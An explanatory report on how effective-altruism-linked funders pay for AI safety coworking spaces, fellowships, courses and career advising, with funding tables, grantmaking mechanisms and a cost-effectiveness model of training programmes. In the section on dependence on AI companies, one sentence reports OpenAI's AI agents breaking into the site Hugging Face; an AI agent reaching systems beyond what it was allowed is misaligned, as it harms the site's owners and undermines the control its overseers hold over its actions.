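# Effective altruism community infrastructure: coworking spaces, fellowships and career advising, and whether they serve AI safety

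## What is community infrastructure, and how did funders come to pay for it?

Community infrastructure is the offices, venues, programmes and services that support people working on a cause, but not the work itself. Examples include a desk in a shared office, a summer course and an hour with a careers adviser. Donors with ties to effective altruism pay for much of the infrastructure in AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence.

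Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and careers do the most good. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What's Effective Altruism?* (2023) gave newcomers malaria and malnutrition as examples, but concern about AI also dates from the movement's early years. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty, and 54% supported at least one of three causes: the far future, AI risk or threats to humanity's existence. These figures come from *History of effective altruism* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

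Two 2022 grants from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that lasted less than nine months, show the difference between infrastructure and direct research. In its June update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) listed $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a professor at Cornell University, to research the theory of alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, with students and collaborators. It also listed up to $490,000 for the ML Safety Scholars Program, a nine-week summer course in machine learning and technical safety topics for as many as 100 students. The program was infrastructure because it paid for teaching, and any research would have to come later, from students who stayed in the field.

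Funders describe spending like that on Scholars as capacity building, or field-building. It aims to increase the number, skill and connections of the people in a field. It overlaps with research. Levine's grant also supported students, and 80,000 Hours points out in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that an academic can spend most of the week on research and still train dozens of people.

### What the money buys

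Shared workspaces house people from different organisations. Constellation in Berkeley, California, and LISA in London are the usual examples, and both host events. Other organisers hold events too. For example, the research nonprofit FAR.AI runs alignment workshops.

A fellowship is a paid, time-limited placement in which a selected group does supervised research or policy work. MATS, in Berkeley, runs one of the leading fellowships in AI safety, and GovAI runs another. The Tarbell Fellowship trains journalists to cover AI and pays them a stipend while they work in professional newsrooms. Other programmes are shorter or less intensive, such as ML4Good's bootcamps around the world and BlueDot Impact's online courses.

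Career services help people decide whether to enter the field and where they might fit. 80,000 Hours and Successif, a smaller organisation, advise individuals. 80,000 Hours also runs a job board and publishes guides to particular careers, including field-building.

Local and university groups, such as AI Safety Tokyo or Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, hold regular meetings where members discuss AI safety, hear speakers or learn together. 80,000 Hours warns that these groups easily fall apart without strong organisers. A few student projects grow beyond their university, such as MATS, which began as a part-time project of students at Stanford.

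### The first organisations

Careers advice is the oldest of these services, and it grew out of a community of donors. In November 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledged to give away a substantial part of their income. In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd quietly started 80,000 Hours, at first called High Impact Careers, to advise people on doing good through their work. MacAskill (2014), in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’*, recalls that the directors of both groups were coming to believe that the best thing each of them could do was persuade more people to live this way. They later called this "movement-building", and what funders now call capacity building developed from it.

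The two groups wanted to hire staff, so they needed a parent charity. Seventeen people voted on its name in December 2011 and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill had expected the charity to be a legal shell with no public presence, but "effective altruism" became the name of the whole movement. A seven-day summit in the San Francisco Bay Area followed in 2013, and in 2015 volunteers set up the Local Effective Altruism Network to help start groups in new places.

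The movement's largest donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, came to it through the charity evaluator GiveWell, which formed a partnership with their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

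Money on this scale changed the advice the movement gave its members. Early on, leading figures encouraged "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job in finance or technology and donating much of the salary. From about 2015 the central organisations played this down, partly because billionaires had committed large sums and people able to do the work now looked scarcer than money. The EA Forum history adds, more tentatively, that growing interest in AI safety may have contributed, since that field had a relatively small funding gap and a large need for technical skill. The shortage of people gave the movement an obvious use for programmes that find and train them.

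By 2021 Open Philanthropy had a team that funded this work. Zabel (2022), in *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, called it by the name in that title, while her colleague Rose (2022), in *[AMA] Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*, called it Longtermist Effective Altruism Community Growth. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a top moral priority. The team's established grantees included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. In 2021 the team also put out an open call for outreach and community-building projects.

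At that time, the team wanted a bigger community. On its recruitment page, Open Philanthropy cited a survey-based estimate that 2,000 to 3,000 people worldwide would call themselves significantly engaged with effective altruism. It used this estimate as a rough guide to the size of the overlapping group it hoped to enlarge, and wrote, "We think this number should be far larger."

### The FTX Future Fund

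Sam Bankman-Fried then became a second very large donor. He had set out at 20 to earn to give, worked as a trader and founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In October 2021 his FTX Foundation announced a fellowship to support people with high-impact projects and, according to the EA Forum, to build an effective altruism community in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters.

The foundation's Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022. In its launch announcement, the fund said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle distribute up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Nick Beckstead led a team of four that included MacAskill. The fund listed AI first among its interests and also included effective altruism itself.

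A team of that size could not examine many proposals closely, so the fund experimented with having other people find projects to support. It gave more than 100 "regrantors" budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each and let them recommend grants from their own networks. Staff checked each recommendation mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. One regrantor read a paper on biological weapons by a law student, Braden Leach, and proposed paying him to work on biosecurity policy full time. The fund agreed within a day, in time for Leach to choose its offer over one from a law firm.

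At the same time, the fund ran an open call and accepted 69 of the more than 1,700 applications it received in three weeks. The staff had hoped to hear from founders outside the movement, such as people from technology companies, but were disappointed that most of the applications that interested them came from effective altruists or people already working on the same problems.

By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments. AI had the most, with 76, but the category "effective altruism" received the most money. Much of the giving went to people who were starting a career or had not yet started one. The Atlas Fellowship got $5 million for scholarships and a summer programme for high-school students. More than 30 individuals got grants to develop their skills or change careers, the smallest of which was $1,450. More than 20 promising university students got between $3,000 and $20,000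 for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety.

This funding ended within days when FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The Future Fund's whole team resigned in an open letter on 10 November 2022, which Reynolds (2022) reported the next morning in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that funded it, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed. People who had planned their next year around such a grant had to look for other funding. Open Philanthropy opened a programme for grantees affected by the collapse, and its review of the year, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, still listed this under effective altruism community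 growth.

### From effective altruism to AI

Open Philanthropy later renamed the programme Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, after the risks that could endanger billions of people. On the programme's page, it described the new aim as increasing the number of people who try to prevent catastrophes, with a special focus on biosecurity and advanced AI. Recruits did not need to be effective altruists, or even friendly, since Open Philanthropy wrote of finding future "partners, critics, and grantees".

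The team also replaced its 2021 call for outreach projects with two new calls. One was for work on risks from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. The other covered effective altruism, biosecurity, forecasting and other subjects, and listed the EA Global conferences as an example of past funding. Open Philanthropy asked AI projects to apply through the AI call, but said the choice was unlikely to affect the outcome. The split may therefore have changed how applicants described themselves more than who got a grant.

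On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It had worked mostly for Moskovitz and Tuna, but by 2025 it was also directing large sums for other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) adds that outsiders confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations, and that "open" had referred partly to publishing nearly every conversation with an expert, a practice the staff had long since given up. The former programmes became funds that any donor can join. One of these, the *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* fund, is separate from the dedicated AI fund and still supports projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement.

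A smaller funder has since made a similar change. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of the Centre for Effective Altruism's EA Funds, had made small, early grants to people and projects since 2017. In August 2026 its managers closed it, and EA Funds opened a Transformative AI Fund with a new full-time team. The older fund's remit covered the long-term future in general, but its *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* acknowledges that in practice the fund had focused mostly on AI for some years.

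It is hard to tell from what the funders have written whether the FTX scandal drove any of this. Coefficient Giving's stated reasons concern its donors and its public image in general. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers wanted to do other work, and found that their more unusual grants created legal trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism and a risk to the movement's reputation. Funders are unlikely to say publicly that they want to distance themselves from an embarrassing name, so their silence proves little. But the movement's interest in AI had been growing since about 2014, well before the scandal.

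### What the largest funder says it will fund

Coefficient Giving's AI call, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, is still open and is the fullest statement of what the money is for. The team asks for projects that bring new people into the field, support those already there or contribute to public discussion of AI and its effects. Individuals and organisations can apply, and part-time projects are eligible.

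The call lists training and mentorship first, and past grantees in that category include BlueDot's courses, MATS and ML4Good. The team has already funded several programmes in technical alignment and suggests that other subjects are more neglected, such as information security for companies that build the most advanced models. It had funded few AI events before this call and now wants more, especially those that introduce newcomers to experienced professionals or bring together groups that seldom meet, such as researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics. It will also support regular groups, such as a reading group for machine-learning engineers in New York. University groups apply through a separate page. Career advising and co-working space appear near the end of the call, under "Other".

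The list goes beyond infrastructure in the ordinary sense to include documentaries, magazines, podcasts and books, which may reach people who will never work in the field.

Coefficient Giving generally excludes research, which it calls "object-level" work, from this call. An academic laboratory is unlikely to get general research funding, but it might get money for a training programme or workshop that it hosts. The team admits that the distinction can be unclear and tells applicants who are unsure to apply anyway.

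## How much is spent, and where does the money come from?

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has grown about sixfold in two years. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. By September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year, including $352 million in August.

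As recently as March, Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might put their time into starting organisations that could use much larger sums in later years. Since then, Coefficient Giving has approved its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These are commitments, so part of the 2026 total will pay for work in later years.

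EA Funds reports that the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the smaller funders described earlier, made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure. The average grant was a little over $40,000, and the total was less than a quarter of the single grant to Resolution. The fund's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million.

### The other funders

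Several other funders expect to grow quickly in 2026. Longview Philanthropy designs giving strategies for wealthy donors, who provide most of the money it moves. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large part of OpenAI. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Schmidt Sciences is Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation. Manifund is an open platform where individual grantmakers make their own funding decisions.

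| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | $350 million | Estimate: growth in the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Estimate: the foundation plans $1 billion for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A plan stated in a job advertisement |
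| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of an announced range of $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million | Expected size of its first round |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Estimate: first half of the year, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | none | $4 million | A plan to expand a small grants programme tenfold |

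Taken at face value, the figures in the table add up to about $490 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 70% to a little over half, mostly because of Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, whose 2026 figures are both estimates.

Even the figures for 2025 are uncertain. The table's figure for Longview comes from a member of its staff, but *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* says Longview moved only about $30 million that year. Coefficient Giving's public grants from its AI fund and its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund total about $400 million, but some have little to do with AI, and the total excludes private grants. SFF's $35 million appears to cover all 89 organisations it recommended in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* says 86% of the money went to AI, which would be about $30 million.

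The table also counts some money twice. Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund all put money into Lightcone Commons, a new platform for joint grantmaking. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, which now makes its own grants. These overlaps are small compared with the total, but they make the number of independent funders look larger than it is.

### How much pays for infrastructure?

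None of these totals separates infrastructure from research. Coefficient Giving's billion covers Resolution's researchers as well as any fellowships and shared offices the funder pays for. Nobody appears to publish the split, but the funder's records allow a rough estimate.

Berger's letter puts technical AI safety grants at $157 million in 2025. Subtracting that from the $351 million leaves $194 million, or 55%, for security and field-building together. Infrastructure must have received less than $194 million, since that figure also includes security work. This upper limit holds only if Coefficient Giving defined the categories the same way both times.

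The second method is to sort individual grants. The database that Open Philanthropy kept before it changed its name lists each grant's title, focus area and usually its amount. Two runs of 25 grants from about 2025 include 11 filed under AI risk or capacity building. Ten of the 11 have amounts. The table sorts those ten into the four kinds of infrastructure described earlier and puts the ones that don't fit at the bottom.

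| Kind | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Workspaces and events | London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) | $1.65 million |
| Fellowships and training | ERA, Training for Good, Speculative Technologies, AI Safety Argentina | $3.38 million |
| Career services | none | $0 |
| Local and university groups | Cambridge AI Safety Hub | $0.21 million |
| Running costs of a grantmaker | EA Funds | $0.60 million |
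| Research, policy and advocacy | Massachusetts Institute of Technology, SeedAI, Good Ancestors Policy | $5.79 million |

The four kinds of infrastructure make up 45% of the $11.6 million, and most of that went to fellowships and training. Sorting grants by focus area alone would have missed some of this money, because Open Philanthropy filed Training for Good's fellowship in European technology policy and a leadership course at Speculative Technologies under AI risk, alongside research. Those two grants total $961,000, almost a fifth of the infrastructure money in the sample.

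Ten grants are a very small sample, and none happens to be very large. Adding a single $20 million research grant would cut the infrastructure share from 45% to 17%. The zero for career services is also misleading, because 80,000 Hours is a long-standing grantee that does not appear in these two runs. Open Philanthropy left the amount blank for one AI research grant, to the University of Texas at Austin. LISA's grant was for general support, so it could spend the money on more than coworking space.

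Together, the two methods suggest that infrastructure received less than half of Coefficient Giving's $351 million in 2025. A reasonable range is a quarter to a half, or roughly $90 million to $175 million, although the lower end is mostly guesswork. Infrastructure's share has probably fallen in 2026, since Resolution, Redwood and Epoch alone account for almost $300 million of new commitments, but the amount it receives may still have risen.

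The capacity-building programme's grants have also become larger. By mid-2025, it had made more than 1,310 grants worth over $500 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*. An earlier version of that page gave the totals as 1,270 grants and $440 million. The grants added between the two versions therefore averaged more than $1 million each, compared with about $350,000 before. For example, MATS received $3.4 million in June 2024, which Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records as two grants for two rounds of its fellowship.

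This money has since become harder to follow. Coefficient Giving now lists the programme's director, Eli Rose, as the team for the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund, for which it lists only about 250 grants, worth over $400 million. It has presumably moved many of the programme's other grants to its AI fund, where they are listed alongside research grants.

For earlier years, the best breakdown comes from the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which studied "meta" funding on behalf of a group of donors called Meta Charity Funders. CEARCH used "meta" to mean work that does good indirectly, by improving the effective altruism movement's ability to help. This category is broader than infrastructure in some ways, since it includes research on which causes to prioritise and efforts to persuade people to donate. It also covers causes other than AI.

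CEARCH found $109 million of meta funding in 2021, $193 million in 2022 and $117 million in 2023, and attributed the swings largely to Open Philanthropy. Over the three years, $274 million of the $419 million went to longtermist work. Programmes to find and develop talent received $121 million, or 29%. Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and SFF supplied 82% of the total, so funding was already very concentrated before the recent growth.

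### How Coefficient Giving chooses grants

At Coefficient Giving, a staff member investigates and recommends each grant. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on its AI grants, describes three sources of grants in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (posted as lukeprog, 2026). Some begin as applications, which the investigator often helps to reshape. Others renew support for past grantees, and staff encourage the best performers to expand. For the rest, staff identify something the field lacks, look for a founder and help that person start an organisation.

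Starting organisations takes the most staff time per dollar, and few people do this work. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide direct AI safety grants. Muehlhauser expected a new recruit to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for SFF, doubted that a shortage of grantmakers should hold up so much money. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, he named five organisations, including MATS and the Tarbell fellowship's parent, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. SFF's temporary evaluators spend a month or two on applications and then direct millions of dollars. Alexander argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving could do it too, or it doesn't and SFF should stop.

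Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap because it wants money from other donors, because its next project may do some good but less than Coefficient Giving requires, or because it is waiting for Coefficient Giving's staff to find time to look at it again. He added that the new recruits would spend most of their time on strategy and creating organisations, while SFF mostly responds to applications. This explains why new projects need experienced staff, but it is less convincing for established programmes, since quicker evaluations would shorten the wait for staff time.

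Coefficient Giving has since moved partway toward Alexander's position. Staff have shortened their investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. They approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. He is founding an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

### How several funders share a grant

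SFF uses a different method, the S-process, to combine the judgements of several evaluators who disagree. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who has taken part four times, explains that each evaluator draws a curve for every organisation showing how valuable each further dollar would be, instead of voting on each application. For example, the first $50,000 might be worth much more than the next $50,000 because it lets a project begin. Evaluators then take turns giving to whichever remaining opportunity they value most.

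Lightcone Infrastructure opened the method to other donors in 2026 through Lightcone Commons. Lightcone's chief executive, Habryka (2026), describes two kinds of participant in *Lightcone Commons*. Evaluators rank projects and say how much money each should get before the next project becomes a better use of it. Funders can also rank projects, or they can rank the evaluators and let them decide. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to the total each is giving in that round.

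Suppose that Ana is giving $4 million in the round and Ben is giving $1 million. Ana thinks a new fellowship should get up to $100,000, while Ben would go up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 in the ratio of their budgets, four to one:

- Ana pays $80,000.
- Ben pays $20,000 of the shared part, and then the last $50,000 alone, which makes $70,000.

The fellowship gets $150,000. Without the rule, Ben could have waited for Ana to pay the first $100,000 and then added $50,000, saving $20,000 for other projects. Ana has the same reason to wait for Ben, and if both wait, the fellowship may get nothing. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes this as a general problem in charity, where every donor would rather give last.

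The rule also lets the software recalculate everything when somebody changes a ranking or a budget. If Ana decided that the fellowship needed only $60,000, she would pay $48,000 of that. Ben would pay the other $12,000 and then $90,000 alone, which would leave him less to spend on everything further down the list. Both see the new result before they commit, and either can leave.

Lightcone Commons has now decided its first round of grants, which Habryka expected to total between $15 million and $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that follows their recommendations and the platform charges 3%, so a recommended grant of $150,000 costs its funders another $7,500.

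No funder or evaluator can block a grant that another wants to make. This makes it easier for unusual projects to find money, but it also means that one enthusiast is enough to get a project funded. The platform's evaluators include Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and Habryka, who therefore both runs the platform and advises its funders.

Evaluators still have too little time under this method. In SFF's 2026 round, Mowshowitz had more than 200 applications even after a first screening, and SFF asked each evaluator for about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz has consistently spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt that the process was breaking down. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip subjects they do not know, which should help, although some applications may then get little attention from anyone.

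### How far the money depends on AI companies

Most of Coefficient Giving's money still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. In late 2025, Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, at about $10 billion more. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and by mid-November 2025 the couple's stake was worth an estimated $500 million, or about 2% of the two sums combined. They had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They have no stake in OpenAI.

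The stake has probably grown a good deal since. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* puts Anthropic's valuation at $380 billion in February 2026, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts its market value at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November. If the stake kept pace, it would now be worth $2 billion or more, still a small part of the couple's wealth.

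Future donors' wealth will depend much more heavily on AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price. Transformer had estimated $37.8 billion in February, so the promised sum roughly tripled in nine months. A fall in the share price could shrink it as quickly. Employees may give large sums too. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of them take part in the company's donation matching, and that Anthropic offered early employees three dollars for each dollar they gave. Many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so the totals for 2026 include little of this money.

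Some of this money will probably go to effective altruist organisations. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

Two corporate funds could be larger still. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund. The company will own the fund outright and says much of its AI safety research will stay in-house. One use it has suggested is dealing with AI's effects on jobs, so independent safety groups may get little from the fund. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion, and can appoint the company's board.

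*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports Berger's widely repeated forecast of around $40 billion a year in charitable spending, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The forecast starts from an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets, and assumes donors would spend 10% of that each year. It covers every cause, from malaria to shrimp welfare, and depends on share prices and on donors spending far faster than rich people usually do.

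The forecast of new money already affects spending. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding partly because it expects new donors, and that organisations need time to hire and plan before those donors' money arrives. EA Funds created the Transformative AI Fund on the same expectation. If the new money comes late or goes elsewhere, some programmes will have hired people without the funding to pay them. Many in the field saw this happen when FTX failed in 2022.

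In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) worries more broadly that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the companies' market value. Stan's example is Redwood, which received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. OpenAI brought Redwood in to help analyse how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If donors with AI shares pay for such work, a crash could cut the investigators' budgets just when companies are under pressure to spend less on safety. Donors might also prefer critics who do not threaten their shares' price, even if they never say so.

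Berger told Smith that his organisation was "definitely not" the "Anthropic Foundation" and that it lacked the personal stakes others have in the companies' rivalry. He also argued that somebody has to pay for this work before governments are ready to regulate. Government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff, he said, and companies should not be left to regulate themselves.

Berger has a good case for now, since most of Coefficient Giving's money does not depend on Anthropic, and Moskovitz and Tuna no longer profit personally from their shares. But the nonprofit that now holds the shares still has a financial interest in Anthropic, because a higher share price means more money to give away. Berger's case will also weaken as donors from Anthropic supply more of the budget. In 2025, donors other than Good Ventures already provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion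 that Coefficient Giving directed across all its causes, more than double what they provided the year before.

Funding from several unrelated sources would protect grantees better than any one donor's assurances, but few such sources exist. Transformer, which has reported on this problem, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.

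## Why pay for people and places instead of research?

Eleven people, a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking staff, work on capacity building, and they gave away more than $150 million in 2025. That is near the top of the range estimated earlier for infrastructure, although the team also pays for books, videos and some work on other risks. Asya Bergal, a team member, defends this spending in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). In 2021 she split her time between grants for capacity building and technical research. She later stopped making research grants because she thought the capacity-building team did several times as much good, perhaps ten times.

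One reason to pay for people and places is what people in the field call the multiplier argument. Suppose a researcher could spend a few months either on more research or on persuading an equally talented friend to take up research for life. If the friend agrees, the field gains a whole career for a few months' work, and the researcher's lifetime contribution almost doubles.

The argument for donors is that capable people are scarce, a little early help can change a career, and careers last for decades, so a dollar spent on newcomers should produce more research than a dollar spent directly on research.

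### What has to be true

If capable people are scarce, extra research money may go unspent, while training gives employers new people to hire. But training helps only if the new people have the skills employers lack, which is disputed, and if employers have time to supervise them. A summer course for undergraduates can't ease the shortage of grantmakers that Muehlhauser describes for years. One commenter on Bergal's post expects people to become scarcer relative to money as Anthropic's shareholders start to donate, which would strengthen the case for funding training.

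Early help also has to achieve something that wouldn't have happened anyway. Bergal collected accounts from people whose work she admires, and they differ a good deal on how much difference early help made. As a Harvard student, Max Nadeau was invited to a small workshop in California, where somebody offered him a job as a teaching assistant on a machine-learning bootcamp. He stayed six weeks instead of the three days he had expected. He then interned at Redwood and now works on technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving. He called the workshop "extremely random" and a major acceleration to his career. His colleague Catherine Brewer thought that friends in Oxford had brought forward a serious interest in AI safety by perhaps six months. Julian Hazell, another colleague, would probably have gone into AI governance anyway, but a grant and a fellowship got him there much faster.

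Nadeau and Brewer could both honestly say that the help they got was important, but it may have been worth very different amounts. A few days in California produced a whole career if Nadeau would otherwise have gone into another field, while the friends in Oxford produced six months of work if Brewer would otherwise have arrived six months later.

The length of a career matters only if people stay in the field and human researchers remain useful for that long. Many funders of this work doubt that human researchers will.

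Comparing this spending with research is difficult, partly because, as Bergal acknowledges, research also attracts people by showing them that there is something worth working on. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees with her that the field does too little capacity building, but wants researchers themselves to do more of it. Newcomers also give up other work, and the good they were doing there has to be subtracted from the benefit of recruiting them. A commenter asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless, or a background in public health, should move to AI safety.

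Bergal's evidence is mostly about whether programmes change careers. She says she has no rigorous way to compare them with direct work, and that opportunities to fund technical research look significantly better than they did in 2021. But she thinks many of the people whom organisations such as METR and Apollo Research are now hiring could start or help lead a capacity-building organisation, and would do more good that way. 80,000 Hours, itself a fieldbuilding organisation, likewise writes that many people left promising research or policy careers and did even more good as fieldbuilders, though this is hard to check. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, was more cautious when Bergal asked him. He did not know how many of the people being hired for research had the ability to do capacity-building work, and thought it "very unclear" whether MATS or Redwood had found the better way to increase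 technical research.

### A model of the value of training

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that has run several training programmes itself, has made the most detailed attempt to compare training with research. It published its model of student programmes in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) and applied the same method to events for professionals.

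CAIS measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning field who is at peak productivity. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling a model. For each participant, CAIS multiplies seven quantities and adds up the result over 60 years:

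- hours of research, as a fraction of a full working year
- the type of researcher, with a scientist counting as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or doctoral student as 0.1
- research ability, relative to the average
- the relevance of the topic, relative to adversarial robustness
- productivity, relative to the peak of that person's career
- a discount for time, which makes each year's delay cost 20% of the value
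- the chance that the person is still working in AI

It then calculates the same total for a world without the programme. The benefit is the difference between the two totals, and the cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by the cost in millions of dollars.

CAIS begins with a simplified example in which a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, who start research in two years and retire 60 years from now. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, whether or not the programme exists. Those who succeed work on adversarial robustness if the programme exists, and otherwise on something of no use to safety. The example ignores discounting, changes in productivity and the chance of leaving.

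- Each student has a 2% chance of 58 useful years, which is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs.
- Ten students produce 11.6 QARYs, and without the programme they would produce none.
- Dividing 11.6 by $0.2 million gives 58 QARYs per $1 million.

Adding only the 20% discount cuts the programme's cost-effectiveness from 58 to 2.9 QARYs per $1 million. A year of research that begins two years from now is worth a little under 0.6 of a year today, and one that begins in 20 years is worth about 0.01, so the 58 years of a career shrink to the equivalent of 2.9. Cost-effectiveness would be 7.7 at a 10% discount and 1.4 at 30%, which CAIS also considers plausible.

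The assumption about what students would have done otherwise matters just as much. If they would have found adversarial robustness on their own six months later, then with the 20% discount the programme produces only 0.3 QARYs per $1 million, about a tenth as much.

CAIS chose a high discount rate because new research fields tend to grow exponentially, so a person who joins when there are three researchers can influence the field far more than one who joins when there are 300. Others might think that the best safety research can't be done until models are more advanced. Someone who expected research to become 20% more valuable each year would trade a year of research today for 0.23 of a year eight years from now, while CAIS would want six years.

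### What the model says about real programmes

The full model includes all seven quantities. CAIS compared its programmes with funding research directly, by paying either a scientist for one year or a doctoral student for five. Either would study trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
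| ML Safety Scholars, an undergraduate course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Direct funding: a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
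| Direct funding: a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The Atlas Fellowship's ten-day programme taught clear reasoning, with some material on AI safety. CAIS estimated its cost-effectiveness in stages. Counting only the cost and the number of students gave 15 QARYs per $1 million. Including the chances of different careers raised this to 39, and including ability and the relevance of the students' later research raised it to 340. Adjusting for productivity, the chance of leaving AI and the discount for time then cut it to 4.7. This last adjustment reduced the estimate more for Atlas than for the other student programmes because Atlas's students were younger and would start research later.

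That result is a poor guide to whether Atlas was worth its cost, because CAIS counted only technical safety research and Atlas had broader aims. The organisers were too busy to discuss the numbers, so CAIS tried to make generous estimates where it was very unsure. But if only research counts, the high cost per student would be hard to outweigh under most assumptions.

CAIS also thought that its own undergraduate course, which it had by then replaced, had changed the relevance of students' later research only slightly. The student group did better than the course partly because it included doctoral students, who were already close to doing research.

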